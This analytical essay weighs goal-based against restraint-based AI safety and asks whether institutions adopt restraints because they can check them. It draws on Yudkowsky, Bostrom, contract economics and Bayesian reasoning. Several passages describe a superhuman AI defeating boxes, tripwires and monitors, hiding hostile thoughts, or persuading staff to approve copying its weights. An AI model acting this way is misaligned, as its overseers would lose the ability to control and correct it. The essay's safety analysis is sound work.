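# Why institutions favour AI safety measures they can check, and what their choice shows

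## The debate over goals and restraints, and the claim examined here

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One broad strategy is to shape a system's goals so that it does not try to do damage. The other is to restrict what the system can do, by cutting it off from the internet, watching its output, limiting who may use it, or declining to release it. Most proposals combine the two. Writers on the subject have disagreed for a quarter of a century over which strategy safety must mainly depend on once AI systems become more capable than the people in charge of them.

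Institutions (regulators, auditors, standards bodies and company boards) face a practical version of that question whenever they must accept or reject a developer's claim that a system is safe. Their rules appear to favour restraints, possibly because outsiders can inspect a restraint much more easily than an AI's goals. If so, the popularity of restraints is poor evidence that they would contain an AI much cleverer than those guarding it.

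### The case for goals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a publication of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early and nearly book-length argument for putting goals first. Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, including systems that had improved themselves far past the human level. The argument depends mainly on including these systems, because a solution that relies on the AI being fairly dim, or on its believing something false, may work well for years and then fail completely when the system outgrows it. Yudkowsky therefore ruled such solutions out and told designers to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force.

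He called this assumption "conservative" in the engineer's sense. A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge might halve the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. In his view, the designers of Friendly AI should likewise plan for an AI that goes from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own advanced manufacturing, and could probably hide hostile thoughts from anyone looking for them. A design that survives these conditions should also survive gentler ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

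Yudkowsky also argued that people imagine AI as a resentful servant and pile up safeguards against a rebellion that would have no cause unless somebody built one in. In *What is Friendly AI?*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he compared this to charging at full speed at a door you believe is locked and finding it ajar. He thought that if hostility did arise, the safeguards would come too late: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

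Seven years later Yudkowsky set out the scope of the doctrine more exactly in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He argued that during development the programmers are smarter, more creative and more cunning than the AI, and can rewrite its code without its consent. He specified that he meant an advantage in wits, not just control of the power supply. Once the AI overtakes them, humans are very unlikely to succeed in changing it against its will, so everything depends on the goals they have already given it. "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security," he wrote. A safety technique for this later stage therefore cannot count on monitoring an unwilling AI, threatening it with superior force, or controlling a button that dispenses its rewards.

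Yudkowsky argued that there may be no time to strengthen the restraints as the system grows. He drew an analogy with Enrico Fermi's reactor of 1942, in which each fission set off on average 1.0006 further fissions and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. An AI that can improve its own intelligence might behave similarly, so that the process would die out if each improvement led to 0.9994 others but accelerate if it led to 1.0006. He conceded that he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory, and that sharp jumps in intelligence were only his best guess. If none came, he thought a slower strategy might be enough, in which most AIs are Friendly and laws require researchers to report their methods or penalise them for damage.

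The goals-not-restraints doctrine, as these texts support it, is the view that lasting safety of a superhuman system must come from its goals. A system is "superhuman" here if it is more capable than its overseers, both people and tools, in the abilities that matter for escaping or defeating oversight. Beating every grandmaster at chess is not enough to qualify, but an AI that can find flaws in its own monitoring software faster than its operators can repair them might, even if it is mediocre at much else.

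The doctrine permits restraints on both weaker and stronger systems. In 2008 Yudkowsky called well-chosen goals the "primary and indispensable" precaution and said they need not be the only one. In 2001 he had expected a Friendly AI to agree to safeguards for its own reasons, since a stray radiation hit on a memory chip might turn it into something it would itself regard as dangerous. But he denied that any of these defences could be trusted if the goals were wrong. A restraint that works perfectly on a weaker system is therefore not a counterexample to the doctrine.

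### Bostrom's vocabulary, and some dissent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two strategies the names that most later writers use, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control limits what an AI can do. Its main methods, as an online reading group summarised them in *Superintelligence 13*, are these:

- boxing, which minimises contact between the AI and the outside world;
- incentives, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays;
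- stunting, which limits its faculties or its information;
- tripwires, which test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line.

Motivation selection tries to influence what the AI wants to do. *Motivation selection method*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four varieties: direct specification (writing out the goals or rules), domesticity (giving the system only modest ambitions), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation (enhancing a mind that already has decent motives).

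Bostrom was less critical of restraints than Yudkowsky. He considered stunting and tripwires useful aids during development, but doubted that a human-designed tripwire would hold a full superintelligence. The two agreed on timing. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains that on Bostrom's account either kind of method has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI may have a decisive advantage over people.

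*Superintelligence 13* collects several objections to the premise. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had neglected simple ways of switching an AI off, including shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expected people to go on reprogramming AIs whose decisions they disliked, as they always had. Both objections draw on experience with systems weaker than their operators, and according to the doctrine, too, such systems can be switched off and corrected. The economist Robin Hanson raised a more fundamental objection. He argued that people trust their neighbours because they share institutions that keep the peace, without knowing whether they share values, and that AIs could live under the same institutions. That is a real alternative to getting the goals right, though it seems to require that no AI can overpower the institutions. The reading group's notes also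 raise the more modest possibility that a restrained AI might do enough useful work to get humanity to a more stable situation. The doctrine concerns lasting safety, so it is compatible with restraints that only have to last a few years.

### What a developer can claim

A restraint-based claim is that a system is safe because of limits placed around it, such as security, access controls, monitoring or deployment restrictions. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that its model cannot send data to outsiders because the model runs on machines with no outside connection. A goal-based claim is that a system is safe because of its goals or dispositions. The same developer might say that the model would not send the data out even with a connection, because training has left it with no inclination to act without its operators' knowledge.

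A regulator can check a physical restraint by sending someone to trace the cables. A claim about an AI's goals is harder to check, as early writers acknowledged. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter retells a story (possibly apocryphal, as he noted) about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted even the photographs held back from training, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it, because all the researchers' tank pictures came from cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. An AI's goals could likewise look right in every test its makers set, then go wrong once it has powers they never tested. The chapter also describes an "easy" future in which people identify the Friendly AIs and give them revocable power. This requires, among other things, that institutions can reliably tell Friendly AIs from unFriendly ones.

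Some restraints act on the AI itself, including boxes, tripwires, and monitors that read its output. Others are meant to stop people who might steal or misuse the system. These include background checks on staff, identity checks on customers, and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A single restraint can serve both purposes. Encryption, for example, hinders spies and may also hinder a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

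Judging the doctrine requires separating security against thieves from containment of the AI, because the doctrine is about an adversary that outthinks its guards, and thieves are human. Stopping every thief wouldn't show that the same measures could contain such an AI. A successful theft wouldn't support the doctrine either, since good goals would not have kept the weights from being stolen, and a thief who has the weights can often retrain the model to behave differently. An institution that agreed with everything Yudkowsky wrote would therefore still want protection against theft. A long list of security rules can't count as a rejection of the doctrine until someone has identified which rules are meant to contain the AI.

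Yudkowsky himself treated controls on people as a separate matter, and his reasoning about them does not depend on an AI outwitting anyone. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, he argues that government restrictions on supercomputers could not prevent AI indefinitely because computing hardware, unlike plutonium, is everywhere and keeps getting cheaper. He could imagine such restrictions working on a small set of very expensive machines.

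### Four questions to ask of a restraint

Suppose a developer has a rule that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights. Someone who asks whether the rule "works" could mean any of four things:

1. Is it in place? The developer may have announced the rule and never configured the software.
2. Does it operate as described? The system should refuse a request from one employee alone, including at night and including from an administrator.
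3. Does it stop today's threats? Thieves might bribe two employees, or find a copy of the weights that the rule does not cover.
4. Would it stop a superhuman system? Such a system might talk two people into approving, or find a route that nobody thought to guard.

An auditor can check records to see whether the rule is in place, and can test whether it works as described by trying to break it. Evidence about whether it stops today's threats takes more work to gather and remains incomplete, but hired attackers and past break-ins provide some. Nobody can test whether the rule would stop a superhuman system without having such a system, and testing it with one risks the escape the rule is meant to prevent. That leaves theory and indirect experiments, such as having weak overseers guard a model stronger than themselves.

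Efficacy means whether a measure reduces the harm it is meant to reduce, and the question about today's threats is the first one about efficacy. A certificate that a control exists and runs as documented can be accurate without showing whether the control reduces that harm.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument that institutions favour restraints because they can check them is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

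A. Institutions mostly adopt restraints.

B. They do so because restraints are checkable and enforceable.

C. Adoption therefore says little about whether the restraints would stop a superhuman system.

Claim A can be tested by reading company policies, statutes and the voluntary commitments that AI companies have made to the White House, and sorting what they require. Rules that oblige developers to produce evidence about a model's goals or dispositions count against the claim. Rules aimed only at thieves and misusers also count against it in a way, because they are restraints but show no preference for restraining the AI over shaping it. Simply counting rules can mislead, since one demanding clause about a model's dispositions may matter more than a page of password requirements.

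Claim B is about causes, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. A measure is checkable if an outsider can confirm it, with acceptable effort and expense, from evidence the developer cannot easily fake. It is enforceable if the rule is stated so that someone can establish a breach and attach a consequence to it. Restraints could have both properties and still have been adopted for another reason. The drafters may have believed that restraints work, or may have been worried about theft. Developers may have had nothing else to offer. The evidence that could separate these explanations includes the reasons the drafters gave, what auditors can confirm about restraints and about goals, and the experience of other fields that had to choose between what they could measure and what they cared about.

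Yudkowsky came close to predicting claims A and B in 2001, when he explained why he did not want Congress to legislate his own theory. He contrasted the theory with a nanotechnology guideline that is relatively easy to verify, under which a self-replicating device should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. With more trouble, an inspector could verify that an AI project had used some of the design features he recommended. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers truly shared a will with their system, or that they had not fooled themselves when they explained their reasons to it. He observed that a law requiring well-organised code can only force a programmer who does not grasp the idea to write code that looks well organised. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if followed and whose observance could be objectively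 verified in court. He thought officials could practically enforce only "adversarial" rules, such as prohibitions the AI cannot override, and he expected those to be unworkable.

This shows that the idea behind claim B is older than the rules it is supposed to explain, so it wasn't made up afterwards to fit them. But this is weak evidence that the claim is true, because Yudkowsky was defending his own approach and his example was a prohibition built into the AI, which is quite different from an access limit or a security audit. In the same pages, he also gave a rival explanation, that people get a psychological boost from anything described as "absolute" or "unbreakable". If so, restraints would be popular even if nobody ever checked them.

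Claim C is about what can be inferred from adoption, and despite its "therefore", it does not follow from claim B alone. Adoption is evidence that a restraint would hold a superhuman system only to the extent that institutions are more likely to adopt restraints that would hold one than restraints that would not. If they are about equally likely to adopt either, adoption is almost no evidence either way. That could be so even if claim B is false, for instance if every institution were concerned only with thieves. Claim B could also be true and claim C false, if the checks that institutions insist on included trials severe enough to exclude restraints that a very capable system could defeat. If claim C holds, it supports the doctrine's defenders no more than its critics, since a restraint that a regulator chose for being easy to audit might still be strong enough.

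## Why an institution would prefer measures it can check

Organisations often regulate what they can check instead of what they care about. Economists mostly see this as a sensible response to limited information, while some sociologists see it as partly ceremonial, a way to look responsible. Claim B could be true under either explanation, but the two lead to different expectations about what an institution will do when a restraint stops working.

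### What a court can verify

Economists distinguish between facts that both parties to a contract can observe and facts that they can also prove to a court, which they call verifiable. Two companies may both know that one of them did shoddy work, but a court cannot enforce their agreement on quality if the judge cannot tell that the work was poor.

Contracts also have gaps because people cannot describe in advance everything they will want. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) imagines a power station that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The station needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Ashy coal costs the station more to burn and the mine less to produce, and the contract may allow the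 mine to deliver it.

His other main example is closer to safety regulation. American governments write detailed contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, work and education. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that these contracts leave large gaps on guards' use of force and staff quality. A company can therefore keep to its contract while saving money by hiring unqualified guards who handle violence badly.

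A rule against deploying an AI with dangerous goals would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove a breach in court.

Hart's own remedy for gaps in a contract is control. Whoever owns an asset decides everything the contract leaves open, so a government that runs its own prison can forbid the warden to hire unqualified guards. A regulator that could halt a release for any reason would have a little of this control and would not need to list every danger beforehand, but it would still need some grounds for deciding when to halt one.

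Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the idea that unverifiable facts must stay out of contracts by showing that a well-designed contract can make people reveal what they know. Suppose the mine's manager reports that coal costs her 10 to supply, and the power station's owner believes the true figure is 6. If the owner challenges her, she pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to sell at 8, halfway between the two figures. If her cost is 6, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the owner collects the fine. If it is 10, she refuses, and the owner pays a fine of the same size. Because both can foresee this, the manager tells the truth from the start. Hart replied that he knew of no one who had used such a contract, and he took this as a sign that people are not as rational as the theory requires.

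Even if people did use these contracts, they would be of limited help with an AI's goals, because a developer may not know what its model's goals are in the way a manager knows her costs. At most, a well-designed contract could get the developer to reveal its honest opinion or test results it had withheld.

### What happens to work that nobody can measure

Some American school reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do several tasks.

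In the simplest version the agent divides effort between two tasks, and the principal can measure only the first, with some error. Pay is a fixed sum plus α times the measured performance, so α is the strength of the incentive. When the agent does some of both tasks, the best value for the principal and agent together is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of measurement error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much extra work on one task adds to the burden of the other. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the numerator shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, possibly to zero or below. The principal may then do best to offer no reward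 for the measured task, even if the measurement is perfect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a sharper result about a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assumed that an hour of work takes the builder the same effort whichever way he spends it, that the job is worthless if he entirely neglects the unmeasured part, and that he will do some work without a bonus. Then a flat fee works better than any bonus or penalty proportional to punctuality. A bonus would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time, whereas a builder on a flat fee does not mind how he divides the hours he is willing to work, so he can follow the owner's wishes.

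A regulator should therefore be wary of relying too heavily on what it can check. If it fines developers for incomplete access logs but can't judge their research into what their models are disposed to do, developers have a reason to move staff from the research to the logs. This risk arises only when the two kinds of work compete for the same people or money. If they don't, or if one helps the other, this argument gives no reason to be more lenient about the logs.

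The second half of the paper comes closer to predicting restraints. An employer can encourage work by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that banning an activity is easier than limiting it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a limit of 2% of the day. They showed that the harder an employee's performance is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be and the more outside activities the employer should ban, including some that would be worth allowing if measurement were better. On this view, a bureaucracy's rigid rules are a good response to poor information. A regulator who cannot judge an AI's dispositions would have a similar reason to restrict what the developer may do with it.

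The result depends on the bans holding. In the model, a salesman cannot get round the rule against selling a competitor's products. According to the goals-not-restraints doctrine, a superhuman system could get round the equivalent rule. The model can therefore explain why a regulator would choose restraints, but it gives no reason to think they would contain such a system.

### When a cruder rule is the better one

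Economists usually prefer taxes to prohibitions, because a tax lets people carry on with a harmful activity if it is worth more to them than the damage it does. Governments often prohibit things anyway. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, attributed this to the cost of catching offenders. If a government taxes Sunday liquor sales, shopkeepers can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books. If it bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past the shop.

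An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Half the firms in an industry gain 12 from operating, the other half gain 4, and each firm does 10 of damage by polluting. With no enforcement, every firm operates and society loses an average of 2 per firm. A working tax of 10 would drive out the firms that gain only 4, for an average gain of 1. A ban would close the whole industry and give zero, which is worse than the tax but better than no enforcement.

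Whether the tax works depends on how much its enforcers gain from a conviction. Suppose that proving any violation in court costs an enforcer 3, that discovering an unpaid tax costs another 5, and that anybody can see a banned factory running. An enforcer who gains 10 from a conviction will pursue both kinds of offender, so the government should choose the tax. An enforcer who gains 6 will pursue only violations of the ban, so the ban is better. An enforcer who gains 2 will pursue neither kind of offender.

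Glaeser and Shleifer added that simple rules make an inspector's work easier for superiors to check and let private people help with enforcement. A neighbour can report a building that breaks the zoning rules but can't tell whether its owner paid a tax. Similarly, a rival company could notice that a developer released a model without a required safety report, but would have trouble telling whether the model had bad goals.

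The same reasoning applies to a choice between two safety rules. Measure G is goal-based and would cut harm by 60 if the firm complied, but an inspector would detect a breach with probability 0.2. Measure R is a restraint that would cut harm by 30, and an inspector would detect a breach with probability 0.9. Complying with either costs the firm 20, and the fine for a detected breach is 50. All amounts are in the same units of money, and the firm cares only about its costs.

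| Rule | Expected fine for a breach | Cost of complying | Firm's choice | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 20 | Ignore | 0 |
| R | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 20 | Obey | 30 |
| R, against a system that defeats it | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 20 | Obey | 0 |

Under the present system, R is the better rule, even though G would prevent twice as much harm if firms followed it. The regulator could make G work by raising the fine above 100, but large fines cause problems when breaches are hard to prove. If inspectors also wrongly accused one compliant firm in ten, complying would reduce the chance of a fine by only 0.1, and the fine would have to exceed 200. At some point, the fine would be more than the firm could pay.

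Now the developer builds a stronger system, and R no longer reduces harm. The inspector finds R running as documented and passes the firm. The inspection is as accurate as before, and the firm still has an incentive to comply. Society pays 20 for no protection, and the regulator cannot tell this from the detection rate or the compliance rate.

This case falls outside Glaeser and Shleifer's argument for choosing the enforceable rule, which assumes that the rule works when people obey it. Their ban is crude because it stops some worthwhile activity, but a factory that closes does stop polluting. If the regulator is unsure whether R will hold the next system, R's expected benefit exceeds its cost of 20 only while the chance of failure is below one third. Inspecting the restraint more often does not reveal that chance.

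### Maps, audits and ceremonies

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott writes that early modern officials badly wanted "legibility", by which he means a society that outsiders could record, compare and understand. Earlier rulers had known very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings or even identities, so their successors introduced surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott compares the results to abridged maps that show only what interests officials, though officials can also use them to remake the territory.

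*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's summary of his book, describes a French tax on doors and windows. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting the openings. The count was an ingenious proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property of real interest. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott thought the damage to their health lasted more than a century.

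Eighteenth-century foresters in Prussia and Saxony went further. They wanted to predict the revenue from a forest, so they sorted trees into five sizes and calculated the timber in a standard tree of each size. Then they planted forests to suit the calculation, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. This gave steady, cheap timber for nearly a century. But they had also cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, which reduced the plants and animals that build soil. Once the soil left by the old forest was depleted, growth declined steeply. For decades, an official who judged the forest by its timber yield would have thought it was in excellent condition.

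Scott's foresters took measurements for a practical reason, not for show. Their employer needed money, and they found a good way to estimate how much the forest would bring in, much as an economist would expect. Scott adds two dangers that are missing from the arithmetic about G and R. People may change the thing being measured to suit the measurement, as the peasants did, and the harm may appear long after everyone has come to trust the scheme.

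Checking can become ceremonial. *The Audit Society*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power, examines why auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power traced its growth to political demands for accountability, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. LSE (the London School of Economics), where he is a professor, describes a shift from direct government to supervision at a distance, through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Organisations introduced performance measures partly to make themselves auditable, so a clean audit could show mainly that an organisation had become good at being audited.

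Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes how keeping an audit trail shapes the habits of staff and disposes them to keep producing auditable records. That would help explain why auditing persists and grows whether or not it improves anything. But Power also argues that auditing can add value. For instance, a record of who copied a model's weights could help somebody investigate a theft, even if the company first kept it to satisfy an auditor.

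The boldest version of the ceremonial explanation comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They wanted to explain why modern organisations have such similar departments, job titles and procedures when their daily work often has little to do with the official plan. They argued that society comes to regard certain structures as proper, and that organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, "independent of the immediate efficacy of the acquired practices and procedures."

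They gave the example of a company that commissions econometric forecasts. The forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads, understands or believes them, and if the company's plan fails, the managers can show that they proceeded prudently. Similarly, a no-smoking sign protects a business from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. A developer's safety committee, or a regulator's requirement to have one, could serve the same purpose.

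A close look at such an organisation's work might show that the approved structures achieve little. Meyer and Rowan argued that the organisation therefore separates the structures from the work, which they called decoupling. Hospitals, for example, count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Managers and outside bodies avoid serious inspection, and accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value.

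This fits claim B less well than it seems to. If Meyer and Rowan are right, institutions adopt measures because they look proper, and would rather not check them very closely. But Power argues that by the 1990s being checked had itself become part of looking proper, so an institution could adopt a measure because it can be checked, even if nobody expected the check to reveal much.

### How to tell prudence from ceremony

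Both kinds of theory predict that institutions will adopt checkable measures, so counting adopted measures cannot distinguish between them. An institution's reaction to the offer of a cheap, credible test of whether a measure works, not just whether it is in place, is more informative. If the institution chose the measure for lack of better information, we would expect it to welcome the test and to repair or drop the measure if it fails. If the measure is ceremonial, we would expect the institution to avoid the test, or to run it and change nothing.

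In the example of G and R, the test might be to have a more capable system try to defeat the restraint under controlled conditions. A regulator that required this test and withdrew its approval after a failure would be acting as the economists expect, but one that kept certifying R because the paperwork was complete would look more like Meyer and Rowan's accrediting agencies.

Refusing a test is harder to interpret than accepting one, because the test may be too expensive or too dangerous to run. A developer's refusal is weak evidence, since a firm has a financial reason to avoid a test it might fail. Even a regulator's refusal could have a mundane cause. Glaeser and Shleifer describe enforcers who care about winning cases rather than whether the cases do any good, and an official like that would ignore evidence about efficacy even without any interest in ceremony.

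How a measure spreads also gives some evidence of why institutions adopt it. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to copy structures that had become accepted elsewhere, even with no evidence that they worked. Their account is favoured if regulators with quite different problems all adopt the same restraint soon after it becomes respectable, and the economists' account is favoured if each regulator adopts it when the cost of checking falls. Both motives may operate in the same office, as Meyer and Rowan themselves allowed, since organisations have to get work done as well as account for it. Field trials of audits in other industries can at least show how often a checked measure also reduces harm.

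### The case for the preference

Institutions should still favour measures they can check, because a measure gives no protection if nobody can enforce it. In the example, a regulator who chose G for its nobler aim would prevent 30 fewer units of harm than one who chose R.

The economist Brad DeLong used a historical example to make a version of this argument in his reply to Scott on Cato Unbound (2010). He argued that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. Under the emperor Justinian, a landlord named Flavius Apion kept armed men who beat tenants when they displeased him. The tenants lived largely out of the emperor's sight, which did not help them. Justinian disapproved of such private forces, but Apion also headed his bureaucracy.

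Scott conceded much of this. He thought administrative simplification was as vital to welfare and freedom as it was useful to despots, and he blamed the worst disasters on its combination with utopian confidence, authoritarian power and a public too weak to resist. He also wrote in Cato Unbound that an official who depends on a local guide, with no independent source of information, is liable to be manipulated by the guide. A regulator who accepts a developer's word about its model's goals is in much the same position, so preferring evidence the developer cannot easily fake is a reasonable defence.

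I find no good answer to this objection where the restraint works.

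## What adoption of a measure can and cannot prove

How much the adoption of a safety measure proves depends on how the institutions chose it. It is hard to test a restraint on an AI system that is more capable than its overseers, so people may rely on the judgment of others instead. They might reason that so many regulators and companies would probably not have adopted a useless measure. This is a reasonable kind of argument, and most people have no better reason for believing that smoking causes cancer. But doctors have also widely adopted treatments that they later abandoned.

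### Adoption in Bayes' rule

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures as an example. For a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000, the odds of dying that year were about 1 to 114. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so learning that the person was that old multiplies the odds by about ten. The chance of death is still only 8%, because the initial odds were so low.

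Here the claim is that a particular restraint would stop a superhuman system, and the evidence is that an institution has adopted it. The table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds that the claim is true.

| How the institution chooses | Chance of adoption if the restraint works | Chance of adoption if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability it works, after adoption | Probability it works, after refusal |
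|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without testing efficacy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| After testing efficacy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| By checkability alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An institution that has not tested whether a restraint works would probably have adopted it even if it didn't work, so its decision barely changes the odds that it does. If the institution had run a good test, the same decision would be strong evidence. The resulting estimate also depends on a person's initial estimate. Someone who finds Yudkowsky's argument persuasive and gives the restraint a 10% chance of working would move to 11% without the test and to 50% with it.

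The last column follows from a rule that Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The average of what you would believe after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the outcome is, must equal what you believe now. Without testing, the institution adopts the restraint 85% of the time, and 0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.5. Anyone who counts adoption in a restraint's favour must therefore be prepared to count refusal against it. In this example, refusal would be more informative than adoption because it is rarer.

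Suppose an institution chooses measures only by whether it can check them, adopting 95% of those it can check and 20% of the others. Suppose also that checkability is unrelated to efficacy, so that 80% of restraints are checkable whether or not they would hold a superhuman system. The chance of adoption is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 both for restraints that would hold and for those that wouldn't, so adoption is no evidence of whether a restraint would work.

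Claim B, that institutions choose restraints because they can check and enforce them, is close to the assumption about how institutions choose, but it doesn't support the assumption about efficacy. Simple mechanisms may be easier to check and harder to subvert, which would push the likelihood ratio above 1. Or they may be easier for a clever system to study and defeat, which would push it below 1. If 60% of the restraints that would hold such a system were checkable, against 80% of those that would not, adoption would lower the probability that a restraint would hold from 0.5 to about 0.45. Nobody can measure how checkability relates to efficacy without superhuman systems to test, so a ratio of 1 is only a starting assumption, though a reasonable one.

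### Whether the institution's evidence carries over

One could object that a regulator's adoption of a restraint is some evidence that the restraint works, because the regulator has probably seen evidence that it does.

Evidence that someone has evidence for a claim usually supports the claim, but there are exceptions. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a full pack and John sees which it is, but you learn only that it is black. This makes it more likely that John saw the ace of spades, and so has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet the card is no more likely to be an ace than before, because two of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as in the whole pack.

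Roche showed that the inference is safe if, once you know whether John has the evidence, the original clue does not make the conclusion any less likely. The card example breaks this "screening-off" condition. If John is not looking at the ace of spades, learning that the card is black lowers its chance of being an ace from 3 in 51 to 1 in 25. Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, later defended the condition against objections from Tal and Comesaña.

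Suppose institutions favour filters tuned closely to the tricks that current models use. Adoption of such a filter is then good evidence that somebody has seen it stop those tricks. But if close tuning makes a filter worse at catching unfamiliar tricks, adoption could be no evidence that the filter would stop a superhuman system, or even slight evidence that it wouldn't.

### What experts, failures and developers could add

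Experts may have vetted the restraint. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first's. If X already endorses a claim, Y's endorsement adds something only if

P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is false)

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A regulator that copied another's rule without redoing the analysis would be one, and even ten such regulators would add no evidence for the rule beyond the first regulator's decision.

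Other philosophers thought this too strict. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objected that people who deliberate together or divide up the work often reach better conclusions than they would alone, even though their opinions are no longer independent. On Miller's view, regulators who criticised one another's reasoning before agreeing on a common rule would deserve more credit than Goldman's formula seems to give them.

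Miller asks what best explains an agreement. He discusses Aviezer Tucker's proposal that shared knowledge is the best explanation if, among other things, the group has no other common property that could account for the agreement. If claim B is right, institutions do have such a property, since they all need something they can check. Miriam Solomon, whom Miller also discusses, doubted that agreement shows shared knowledge even in a mixed group, because unrelated motives can lead to the same conclusion. For example, a regulator that wants protection from thieves and a company board that wants a defence against lawsuits might both adopt the same access controls.

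People can also agree less than they appear to. Miller describes how leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses in a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and partly because they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. In other cases people agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. Two regulators could both call a restraint "effective" when one means effective against thieves and the other means effective against the AI.

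Miller treats a group's official view as something its members have agreed to take for granted, whether or not they believe it. An agency could likewise adopt a restraint for present purposes even if most of its staff doubted that the restraint would hold a much stronger AI system.

Goldman thought an outsider's best evidence for choosing between experts might be their past records. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Security experts build up a similar record as thieves succeed or fail, so their vetting gives some evidence about whether a restraint stops today's threats. Nobody has a record of containing superhuman systems, so on that question experts can offer only arguments, and it is better to examine these than to count the people who accept them. A contribution to *argument screens off authority*,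 a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives this as general advice but makes an exception for global warming, where an outsider could never check all the observations. Containment of superhuman systems is nearly the opposite case, because there are few observations to check and most of the arguments are short enough to read.

Institutions can also learn from failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to assure safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not encourage developers to assess safety comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as an alternative, in which the developer must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Although the accidents exposed a weakness in the old method, they couldn't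 show that safety cases worked. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do, although practitioners mostly consider them effective and they are recognised best practice in the UK.

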